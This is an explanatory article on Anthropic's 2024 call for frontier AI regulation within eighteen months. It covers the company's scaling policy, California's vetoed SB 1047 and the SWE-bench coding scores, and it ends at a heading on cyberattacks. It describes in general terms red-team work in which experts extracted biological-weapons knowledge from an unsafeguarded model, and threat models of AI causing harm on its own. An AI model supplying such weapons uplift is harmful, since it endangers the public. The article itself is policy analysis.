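# Anthropic's 2024 warning that governments had eighteen months to regulate frontier AI

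## Anthropic, its scaling policy and AI law in October 2024

On 31 October 2024 the American AI company Anthropic urged governments to take action on AI policy within the next eighteen months. *The case for targeted regulation*, a statement on the company's website, opened with this appeal and warned that the chance to prevent risks in advance was "closing fast". Eighteen months from publication ended on 30 April 2026. Anthropic never named that day, but it is a convenient date for checking what AI systems had become able to do and what governments had done about it.

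The statement dealt with catastrophic risks, chiefly people using AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but also AI systems doing serious damage on their own. Anthropic already had an internal policy for such risks, which it offered as a prototype for law. It had just spent the summer arguing over the details of a California bill that would have made similar policies compulsory.

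### The company and the frontier

Anthropic develops the Claude family of AI models. In a July 2024 letter to a California lawmaker, Anthropic (2024) described itself as a San Francisco AI safety and research company that builds some of the world's most powerful AI systems and deploys them to millions of people. Its backers included Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*.

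Consumers use Claude through an app, much as they use OpenAI's ChatGPT. Businesses pay to connect their own software to the model. In both cases the model is general-purpose, so it can summarise a contract and also answer questions about virology. Anthropic was therefore asking governments to regulate its own main product, along with those of its competitors.

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers have mostly used computing power instead, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In the United States, the usual threshold in 2023 and 2024 was 10^26 operations. This number is only a proxy for danger, and much of the argument over AI law has been about whether it is an acceptable one.

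### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic first adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect on 15 October 2024, sixteen days before the statement. In it Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk at an acceptable level.

Under the policy, Anthropic must apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, a defined ability that makes the current safeguards inadequate. The company calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and took the idea from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. According to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), ASL-1 suits very basic systems such as chess programs, and all of the company's models then operated under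 ASL-2. That level involved training models to refuse harmful requests and maintaining security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers. Anthropic had not yet worked out which abilities would require ASL-4.

Two thresholds would end reliance on ASL-2:

- **CBRN weapons.** A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The test compares what these people could achieve with the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given money and up to a year. People in the field call the difference "uplift".
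- **AI research and development.** A model crosses this one if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress.

To quantify "dramatically", Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to early 2024 the computing power behind leading models had grown 4.2 times a year, while better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8 and improvements after training a factor of 3. Together, these multiply to about 35 times a year in "effective compute". Two years of such growth in a single year, an increase of 35 × 35 or roughly a thousandfold, would cross the threshold.

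The policy set no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic listed them only as a capability that needed investigation and might one day need stronger safeguards. This is a little awkward, given how heavily its statement two weeks later relied on evidence about cyber capabilities.

ASL-3, the next level up, consisted of a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard covered misuse of a model by its users. Anthropic would have to map the ways an attacker might exploit the model, build several layers of defence, and show through adversarial testing that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. It would also have to monitor use and fix any bypass quickly. The security standard covered theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run it. Anthropic would have to protect them well against criminal gangs, terrorist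 groups, corporate spies and its own staff, and expected this to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. The standard did not cover attacks by states that specifically targeted the company. A model that reached the CBRN threshold had to meet both standards, and one that reached the AI research threshold had to meet at least the security standard.

Under the policy, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was still well short of each threshold. It had to test versions of the model without safety training, since an attacker might strip that training out. If it could not make the case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. If the ASL-3 safeguards were then not ready, the company would use interim measures or, failing those, withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard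 was in place.

Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the policy. The chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer", a role then held by co-founder Jared Kaplan, decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. They shared their decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consulted on changes to the policy. About once a year, an outside reviewer would check whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe. The board could change the policy, and the October version loosened parts of it. The maximum time between full assessments rose from three months to six, and a model's ability to replicate autonomously no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards. In a footnote, Anthropic also reserved the right to lower the safeguards if a competitor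 pressed ahead without equivalent ones, in which case it would lobby the US government to step in. Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026.

In its first review of its own compliance with its scaling policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and that in some others it might have got slightly better performance out of its models with standard techniques. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. That may well be right, but outsiders had only Anthropic's word for it. The company conceded in its October statement that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether any AI company was keeping to such a policy.

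### SB 1047 and the veto

California State Senator Scott Wiener's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024 but did not become law. The amended text, which the online archive AGORA lists among its AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and to expensive modifications of them.

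Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down, and publish a "safety and security protocol", roughly an RSP. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a CBRN weapon, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little supervision, or comparably grave harm. A developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026, made developers report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours, and protected whistleblowers. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 per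 cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

Anthropic opposed an earlier draft of the bill as it stood, and its letter of 23 July 2024 took the position known in Sacramento as "support if amended". It objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement, under which the state could sue a company for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. The company argued that nobody yet knew what the best precautions were and that officials might well mandate the wrong ones. It preferred deterrence, in which companies would write their own protocols and be honest about them, and a poor protocol would count against the developer in court if a catastrophe followed. The legislature took some of this advice.

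| Anthropic's request in July | The amended bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing state agency gained some of its powers, under a new Board of Frontier Models |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Narrowed, but the Attorney General could still seek a court order over any breach |
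| Let the quality of a protocol bear on whether the developer took "reasonable care" | Added |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Removed |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud-computing customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept at 72 hours |
| Limit whistleblower protections to direct employees | Contractors working on these risks still covered |

On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. In this second letter Anthropic (2024) put the bill about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and judged that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". Amodei set out pros and cons but did not ask Newsom to sign, so press reports that treated the letter as an endorsement slightly overstated it. The letter already contained much of the October statement. Amodei wrote that serious misuse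 could be possible in as little as one to three years, that Congress would probably not act in time, and that any law needed transparency, incentives to make safety plans effective, and as little collateral damage as possible.

Other companies were more hostile. The Journal listed OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the bill's opponents, who argued that it would stifle innovation and burden smaller developers. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead.

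Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to its threshold, which was based on cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for imposing strict standards on large models even for basic functions, whether or not the models were used in high-risk settings.

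The bill's text supports his point about small models. A state agency could have revised the 10^26 figure from 2027, but the $100 million floor was fixed, so a cheap model specialised in biology would have stayed outside the law whatever its capabilities. His point about basic functions is harder to reconcile with the bill's purpose. Someone looking for help with a pathogen may well use the same general chatbot as everybody else. Anthropic gave a similar reason a month later for regulating models rather than uses.

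Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He thought a California-only law might be warranted if Congress did nothing, provided the law was based on evidence.

### What the law required at the time

After the veto of SB 1047, frontier developers in the United States were still governed mostly by their own promises. Several had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, agreed to publish frameworks like the RSP. No regulator could fine a company for breaking these promises.

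The nearest thing to a binding federal rule was President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. In the order (Federal Register, 2023), Biden told the Commerce Department to require companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations (or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of adversarial safety tests. The order did not oblige companies to pass those tests or to hold back a dangerous model. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, according to *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The regulation was still a proposal when Anthropic published its statement.

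The European Union had gone further on paper, having enacted its AI Act by the summer of 2024. Here, a law is *enacted* when the legislature has adopted it and any required signature is in place, *in force* when it binds companies, and *enforceable* when a regulator can penalise those that break it. EU lawyers use the second term differently. They say the Act "entered into force" on 1 August 2024, although this formality created no immediate duties, as Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Tracker* points out. The rules for general-purpose models bound companies only from 2 August 2025. They would become enforceable in August 2026 for new models and in August 2027 for existing ones, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU AI Act* (2025). The earlier of those dates fell three months after Anthropic's eighteen months ran out.

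Under American law, a federal law can preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. SB 1047 included a clause saying it would not apply wherever federal law preempted it. Anthropic said in October that it would prefer a single federal law, which could preempt state laws, with state laws as a backstop in case Congress was too slow. Congress could also use preemption to replace state rules with weaker ones.

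Donald Trump won the US presidential election on 5 November 2024, five days after the statement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that he rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. This removed the basis for the federal reporting duty.

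## What the statement argued and what it asked for

Anthropic wanted a law passed soon to back up the voluntary promises that then governed frontier developers in the United States. Its argument can be divided into six steps, though the company did not number them. Some steps are much better supported than others.

### The argument in six steps

1. **AI capabilities are rising fast.** Anthropic had good public evidence for this. It cited large gains within a year on tests of programming and graduate-level science, and a finding by the UK AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, that models could supply expert-level knowledge of biology and chemistry. It also mentioned progress on unreleased systems inside AI companies, which readers had no way to check.
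2. **The same capabilities can cause serious harm.** Here the evidence was mostly internal. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, the staff who probe its models for dangerous abilities, had found that models could already help with a broad range of tasks involved in cyberattacks. For CBRN weapons, the company conceded that the uplift was "still relatively small", though growing rapidly. It gave no figures for either finding, and no evidence at all about AI systems doing damage on their own.
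3. **The dangers may arrive soon.** This is a forecast, which Anthropic made by extending the recent trend. It admitted that "we don't know exactly when the real dangers will arrive".
4. **Good rules take time to design, so governments should start early.** Anthropic asserted this without argument. The history of SB 1047 lends it some support, since months of amendments still ended in a veto.
5. **Delay makes bad rules likelier.** Anthropic warned of "knee-jerk regulation" that would hold back progress and fail to prevent the risks as well. It gave no example from another industry and did not explain how this would come about. Presumably it had in mind a legislature acting in a panic after an accident.
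6. **Company scaling policies are a workable prototype for law.** The evidence was Anthropic's own year with its RSP, which it said had pushed it to hire security and safety staff and to spell out how its models might be misused.

The evidence for the last step is weaker than it looks, because no Anthropic model had yet triggered the expensive ASL-3 safeguards. The company could report that testing its models against the thresholds was manageable, but it did not yet know whether a company could cross a threshold, meet the ASL-3 standards and stay competitive.

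Much of the urgency depends on the claim that late rules would be bad, but early rules may be bad too, because nobody yet knows what works. Amodei had made this point in his August letter to Newsom, where he wrote that the "key dilemma" of AI regulation is that fast progress makes rules urgent and also keeps changing the best way to reduce the risk. He proposed adaptable rules, such as requiring companies to have a safety process without dictating its content. He wrote that stricter rules, like those for aircraft and cars, could follow in perhaps two to three years.

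Amodei returned to the danger of bad early rules in a November 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He predicted that if companies had to hire ten lawyers and run pointless tests on harmless models, there would be a backlash within six months and then a lasting consensus against any regulation. His concern about both haste and delay is coherent, but it makes the eighteen-month deadline harder to defend on the need for speed alone.

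In the interview, Amodei also explained better than the statement had why voluntary policies were not enough. The statement's only reason was that society would want reassurance that companies were keeping their promises. Amodei argued that it does little good for three out of five companies to be careful if the other two are not, and that nobody should trust companies to follow voluntary plans with no one watching.

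### Where the dates come from

Anthropic did not explain how it arrived at eighteen months. The closest it came to an explanation was its reminder that "about a year ago" it had warned of real risks in the cyber and CBRN domains within two to three years.

That warning dates from July 2023, fifteen months before the statement. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July that within two to three years AI might greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale biological attack. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the next day, describes the research behind this. Over six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to extract dangerous information from a model without the monitoring that protects the public version. The model sometimes produced expert-level knowledge,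 but rarely in most areas, and larger models did better. Anthropic expected the risk to become real "in the next two to three years, rather than five or more".

Amodei called this a "straightforward extrapolation". Making a biological weapon involves some steps that textbooks and Google do not cover, and the models of 2023 could fill in a few of them, "incompletely and unreliably". He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithmic efficiency was roughly doubling every year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year. But no formula converts that growth into a date when the models' unreliable help would become dangerous. His estimate of two to three years was an informed judgement, and other experts could reasonably have made a different one.

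Anthropic's 2024 summary made the forecast broader and less conditional. The 2023 post gives a date for biology alone. Amodei also told the senators he was worried about cyberattacks, chemistry and nuclear technology, but he described no research on them and said only that "we suspect that similar misuse may be possible" in those areas. Both documents also concern models without adequate safeguards, a condition the company left out in 2024. That condition matters when checking the forecast, because if 2026 passed without an AI-assisted biological attack, the forecast might have been wrong or the safeguards might have worked.

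Anthropic's forecast of two to three years, counted from July 2023, gives a period from July 2025 to July 2026. The deadline of 30 April 2026 falls nine months into it. Counting from "about a year" before the statement gives roughly October 2025 to October 2026, with the deadline in the middle. Either way, if governments took the full eighteen months to act, the danger might already have arrived by Anthropic's own forecast.

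| When | What Anthropic or Amodei said | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Serious biological risks in two to three years | July 2025 to July 2026 |
| August 2024 | Serious misuse in "as little as 1-3 years" | August 2025 to August 2027 |
| October 2024 | The next year is critical for agreeing a framework | 31 October 2025 |
| October 2024 | Governments should act within eighteen months | 30 April 2026 |
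| November 2024 | Amodei will worry if nothing has happened by the end of 2025 | 31 December 2025 |

The August 2024 estimate doesn't fit well with the statement. Anthropic wrote in October that it was "substantially closer" to the risks it had forecast. Ten weeks earlier, Amodei had given a range that started one month later and ended thirteen months later than the original. Perhaps "closer" meant only that time had passed and progress had continued as expected. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Amodei said things had "proceeded apace" since his testimony, which suggests the risks were approaching on schedule rather than early. He also said he was not worried yet, because "the risks aren't here yet".

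Anthropic called it critical that policymakers, companies and safety advocates develop a framework "over the next year", which meant by October 2025. That date has had much less attention than the eighteen months, but it may be more practical. A new California bill on the timetable of SB 1047 would have had only one chance, in 2025, to become law before the eighteen months ended.

Anthropic did not say whether governments only had to enact rules by the deadline or also had to have them in effect. In the EU, a year passed between the AI Act's entry into force and its first duties on general-purpose models. With a similar delay, an American law enacted on 30 April 2026 would not have bound anyone until spring 2027, well after the period in the 2023 forecast.

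### The three elements

Anthropic named three elements that it said any effective law would need. It did not attach a draft bill, and it said it was not committed to any particular way of combining the elements.

**Transparency** came first, and Anthropic was most specific about it. Companies would have to publish a policy like the RSP that outlines their capability thresholds and the safeguards each threshold triggers. They would also have to publish risk evaluations of each new generation of their systems. Anthropic also asked for "some mechanism" to verify that what companies publish is accurate.

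The request for verification is the vaguest of these, because either a minimal law or a demanding one could be said to provide "some mechanism". A minimal law could ban false statements, which Anthropic had favoured in its July letter on SB 1047. Such a ban might deter lying, but the authorities would still have to find out about a lie, probably from a whistleblower. A more demanding law could follow the framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June of that year, after the deadline. Under that framework, an independent evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, examine the company's most capable models and publish a review.

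The second element was **incentives for better safety practice**. Anthropic pointed out that without them, a company could comply by publishing a very weak policy. Regulators might list the threats a policy has to address and leave the details to the company, or set standards for the policy itself. They might also compare companies' policies and hold to account any company that was clearly below the others' standard. Anthropic was unsure which mechanism would be best and insisted only that it be flexible.

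The October list was a shift from the summer. In July Anthropic had preferred liability after a catastrophe to official standards. In August Amodei suggested stronger liability, insurance rules, or private regulators with a stake in preventing disasters. The October list leaves more room for direct standards. It does not mention liability by name, but it allows for "indirect" incentives. It is hard to tell whether the company had changed its mind or was trying to offer something to everybody after the fight over SB 1047.

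The last element was **simplicity and focus**. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", easy to understand, and free of burdens unrelated to catastrophic risk. The proposal left out deepfakes and child safety because Anthropic was focusing on risks that existing law handled poorly and that arose in the largest models. The aim is reasonable, but opponents of regulation can use it more easily than the other two, because almost any duty on a company is a burden and Anthropic gave no test for which burdens are necessary. It accepted that some burden was unavoidable and hoped that a small one would greatly reduce risk.

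The elements can be turned into questions to ask of any law:

| Element | Question | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Must companies publish a safety policy? | A policy with capability thresholds and the safeguards they trigger |
| Transparency | Must they publish test results? | A risk evaluation for each new generation of models |
| Transparency | Can anyone check what they publish? | An auditor, evaluator or regulator with access; a ban on false statements counts in part |
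| Incentives | Does a weak policy cost the company anything? | Minimum standards, liability or a regulator that can object |
| Simplicity and focus | Does the law stick to catastrophic risks from frontier models? | Few unrelated duties, and terms that a company can follow |
| Timing | How far had the law got by 30 April 2026? | Enacted, in force or enforceable |

SB 1047 would have done well on some of these, with its outside audits and its standard of reasonable care. It would have done worse on focus, at least in Anthropic's view, because it kept identity checks that the company thought duplicated federal rules.

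Anthropic's list did not include a computing threshold, the size of penalties, the agency that should be in charge, or a test that models must pass. The company had asked for more in 2023, when Amodei told the Senate that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release, with checks during training too. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially and that the slowdown might be necessary.

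Under the 2024 proposal, a company could in principle publish an honest report that its model was dangerous and still release the model. Only incentives would discourage the release, and Anthropic had left open what those would be. By June 2026, Anthropic had moved back toward its earlier view. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes transparency alone as "no longer sufficient" and calls for governments to have authority to block or deter dangerous deployments.

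### Washington or the states

Anthropic preferred a federal law because it would be uniform across the country, could draw on the government's expertise in bioterrorism and cybersecurity, and would strengthen the American position in talks with other countries. The company still recommended working on state laws at the same time, as a backstop.

Anthropic did not say how strong a federal law should be before it preempted state laws, so its wording allowed a weak federal law to cancel a stronger state one. Its June 2026 framework set a minimum, opposing preemption unless Congress enacts a regime at least as strong as the one the company was proposing.

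Anthropic suggested the same three elements for other countries, along with common standards and mutual recognition so that a company would not have to prove the same thing separately to every government. It addressed its appeal to act within eighteen months to "governments" in general and set no separate timetable for other countries.

### Models, uses and companies

Many critics of SB 1047 thought the law should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Anthropic disagreed, mainly because a chatbot like Claude is a general product. It argued that a regulator who tried to list every use in advance would miss some, whereas safety measures in the underlying model affect all of them. The company granted that distinctions by use might make more sense for business software built on its models, but said that much of this software also lets people talk to the model fairly freely.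 It also argued that training a base model is the easiest thing for a government to track, because it takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

The usual objection is that computers are general-purpose too. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard as arguing that a model's maker can't prevent every harmful use, just as the makers of web browsers, calculators and word processors can't. On this view, making developers liable would leave such tools to big businesses with well-funded legal teams. Perault (2025) made a similar case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had opposed SB 1047. He wrote that no single law governs how computers are built, and that someone who attacks a person with a hammer is guilty whatever the rules on making hammers. He thought governments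 should enforce existing laws against fraud and discrimination, and train prosecutors to do so. The firm invests in AI start-ups, which would gain from lighter rules on developers, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Anthropic had already argued in its July letter that developers have a duty to look into catastrophic uses of their models and to take reasonable steps against them. It reasoned that if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, the manufacturer is not to blame because it had no realistic way to prevent this, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help.

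This seems right for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can also watch for abuse and cut off a customer. It works less well once other people hold the weights and can train the refusals away. Perault's approach of punishing the user afterwards is sensible for fraud, but it is not much use against someone willing to die in a biological attack, and it does nothing for the victims.

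A subtler criticism came in July 2025 from Dean Ball, whom Amodei had praised in the podcast interview as a scholarly analyst of how regulations go wrong. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) found fault with both rules on AI use and rules on models. They argued that rules on use can be at least as burdensome as rules on models, because they raise costs for every business that adopts AI. Rules on models need some way to pick out the dangerous ones, and the usual measure, training compute, was becoming less reliable.

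Their main example was OpenAI's o1, a model from September 2024 that reasons at length before it answers. It performs better when given more computing power while answering, which a limit on training compute does not capture. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, yet almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Even counting training compute is awkward, because lawmakers have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing power used to generate artificial training data.

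Anthropic's statement recommended base models as the easiest thing to regulate, but it also cited o1's science score as evidence of rapid progress. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the large companies at the frontier instead, perhaps any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research. This is closer to the three elements than it sounds, since an RSP is already a policy for a whole company. The June 2026 framework combines the two approaches. It covers companies that develop models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development.

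### Open-weight models

Some developers publish the weights of their models so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Anthropic wanted the law to be neutral about this. It said regulators should go by "empirically measured risks" and give open-weight models more or less scrutiny only if uniform tests showed them to be more or less dangerous. It also wanted the law to give developers a reason to deal with any special risks that openness created, such as the ability to retrain a model on any data.

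In practice, a neutral test might well be harder for open models to pass. A company that hosts its own model can count its filters, its monitoring and its power to withdraw the model as safeguards. A developer that has published the weights loses most of these, including the power to withdraw the model. Anthropic had raised this problem in 2023, when it warned that people might extract dangerous biological abilities by adapting sufficiently capable open models. The 2024 statement does not say what a developer should do if no adequate safeguard for an open model exists. Keeping the weights private may be the only option, which is what supporters of open models fear from regulation.

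### What would count as right or wrong

The warning combines a prediction about AI with two predictions about government, and they could easily come out differently.

The prediction about AI was that models would pose real cyber and CBRN risks by about July 2026. It would be right if, by then, models without safeguards gave people substantial help with a serious attack that they could not have got from a search engine, even if no catastrophe occurred. It would be wrong if careful trials still found only the small uplift seen in 2024. Good scores on science questions would not show whether it was right, because someone who knows the answers may still fail in the laboratory. However, Anthropic had warned only that models "might" pose real risks, which would be consistent with no such risks appearing.

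One prediction was that governments were running out of time to prevent the risks in advance. Testing this would mean finding something they could have done before 30 April 2026 but not afterwards, such as keeping a dangerous model's weights from spreading. If a law passed in 2027 would work about as well as one passed in 2025, the deadline was at best a useful way to prompt action. Anthropic never described how to tell when the chance had passed, so anyone could claim in any year that it was still running out.

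The other claim was that late rules would be worse. This is easier to check, at least roughly, by comparing laws made before and after the deadline against the same criteria. A fair comparison also has to examine why a late law was bad, because lawmakers can write clumsy rules at any time, and Anthropic specifically claimed that delay would lead to rushed ones.

"Take action" is too vague to test on its own, because a government could say it had acted by holding a hearing, funding a testing institute or enacting a binding law. The three elements make the phrase more specific, and the fairest reading is that Anthropic wanted a law that meets them, but the company did not say how many governments had to pass one.

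Anthropic's RSP contains a sharper test of the danger than the statement does. Its CBRN threshold specifies who is getting help, what they are trying to do and what they could have managed without the model. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Amodei said he would not be surprised if a model required ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, and would be very surprised if it took until 2030. Because the burden of proof is on the company, a move to ASL-3 could mean that a model was dangerous, or only that Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger.

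## The coding and cyberattack evidence, and what followed

In October 2024, most of Anthropic's public evidence about cyberattacks came from a programming test called SWE-bench. Anthropic reported that AI models solved 1.96% of the test's problems in October 2023, 13.5% in March 2024 and 49% in October 2024. But SWE-bench tests the ability to repair software, not to attack it. The three scores also come from different sets of problems, and the systems tested had very different tools.

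### How SWE-bench works

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature posts an "issue" there. A programmer with a fix submits it as a "pull request", which the people running the project can merge into their code.

In *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues turned these records into an exam. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, the small programs that check whether the code works. They ran these tests on the code with and without the human fix, and kept only tasks where the fix made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

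For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code. A script applies the patch and runs tests that the model cannot see. The patch must pass every test that failed because of the bug, plus others (typically about fifty) that check whether it has broken anything else, and there is no partial credit. An average project contains 438,000 lines of code and the average human fix changes about 33 of them, so much of the difficulty is in finding the right place to edit.

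### Three scores from three different tests

In the 2023 test, Anthropic's Claude 2 could not browse the project or run any code. A simple keyword search picked some files for it, and it had to write its patch in one attempt. In the setting that produced the 1.96% score, the search supplied at least one of the files that needed changing in only about 35% of tasks, so Claude 2 usually had to repair files it had not seen. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the right files, its score rose only to 4.8%, which suggests that Claude 2 was itself weak at the task, even without the poor search.

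Devin, a product of the start-up Cognition, is an agent: a model connected to tools that let it work in a series of steps. It could look around the project, run the code, read the error messages and try again, for up to 45 minutes per task. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) says Devin solved 79 of a random sample of 570 tasks, or 13.86%. Anthropic's figure of 13.5% is slightly off, but the difference is small compared with the sample's margin of error of about three percentage points. Cognition warned that neither of Claude 2's scores was strictly comparable with Devin's. It used the higher one, 4.8%, as its main comparison, while Anthropic used the lower one and left out the warning.

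Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also worked as an agent, scored the 49%. Anthropic explained in an engineering post that the score came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks selected from the original 2,294. The company did not mention the change of test in its October statement.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the original tasks, with three of them looking at each one. OpenAI rejected any task in which at least one developer found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of them, mostly because the hidden tests might fail a correct solution or because the issue was too vague. Cognition had already found one task that nobody could pass without guessing the exact wording of an error message. Scores rose after these tasks were removed. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original set and 33.2% of Verified with the same tools.

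| | Claude 2, October 2023 | Devin, March 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All 2,294 | Random sample of 570 | 500 human-checked tasks |
| Who finds the right files? | A keyword search | The agent | The agent |
| Can it run code and retry? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 1.96% | 13.86% | 49% |
| Rough equivalent on the original set | 1.96% | 13.86% | 24% |

The last figure in the table is an estimate. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet benefited from the easier test as much as GPT-4o did, then 49% on Verified corresponds to 49 × 16 ÷ 33.2, or about 24%, on the original. Claude may have benefited more or less than GPT-4o, but the estimate is reasonably close to the best score on the original set in August 2024, which was 20%. On this basis, scores rose about twelvefold in a year rather than twenty-fivefold.

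Better tools account for some of the remaining increase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on Verified with Anthropic's tools, 38% on the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Princeton University's HAL team, and 53% with the system described in Neubig and Wang's *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1*. OpenAI reported a wider range for GPT-4, which scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, depending on the software around the model.

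An updated version of the SWE-bench paper has something closer to a controlled comparison. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, scored 3.79% with the same kind of keyword search that Claude 2 had used. The newer model alone roughly doubled the score, while Devin's score that month was seven times as high as Claude 2's. Another agent, SWE-agent, reached 12.47% in the same month, according to the SWE-bench website, so good tools could apparently get scores like Devin's out of the models of the time.

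Anthropic's claim that models had "rapidly advanced" at coding still holds, since a twelvefold improvement in a year is rapid. Testing a model together with its tools also makes sense for judging danger, because attackers can build tools too. The three scores are much less useful for extrapolation, because letting a model run code and switching to an easier test were both one-time changes.

### How the test lost its value

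Scores kept climbing after the statement. By February 2026 the best result on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI announced there that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped create, and urged other companies to do the same.

One reason was that many of the remaining tasks were still faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found that 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole test, had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very good programmer.

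OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning models had seen the questions and answers during training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all recite details of some tasks or their official solutions, sometimes word for word. Jimenez and colleagues had looked for signs of this in 2023 and mostly found little difference between scores on older and newer issues. By 2026 the tasks had been public for over two years.

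The top score on the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests models, was 97% as of September 2026. Vals AI has since retired the test. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's auditors considered nearly impossible. The auditors may have been too strict, or the model may have learned from its training data what the hidden tests required. Brand and Denain (2025) found fewer faults in an earlier review, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimating that 5 to 10% of the tasks were invalid.

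Even without these problems, a near-perfect score would show skill at only part of a programmer's work. Brand and Denain found that nearly half of the tasks came from a single project, the web framework Django, and that about 90% of all the tasks would each take an experienced engineer less than an hour. They concluded that a model that mastered the test could fix small and medium-sized bugs in Python projects. This is useful, but professional programmers also design new systems and deal with vague requests.

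Scores also continued to depend on the testing software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that an upgrade to its testing software in February 2026 raised scores significantly. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later found serious faults in about 30% of that test's public tasks as well, according to the news site NeuronFeed.

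### From fixing software to attacking it

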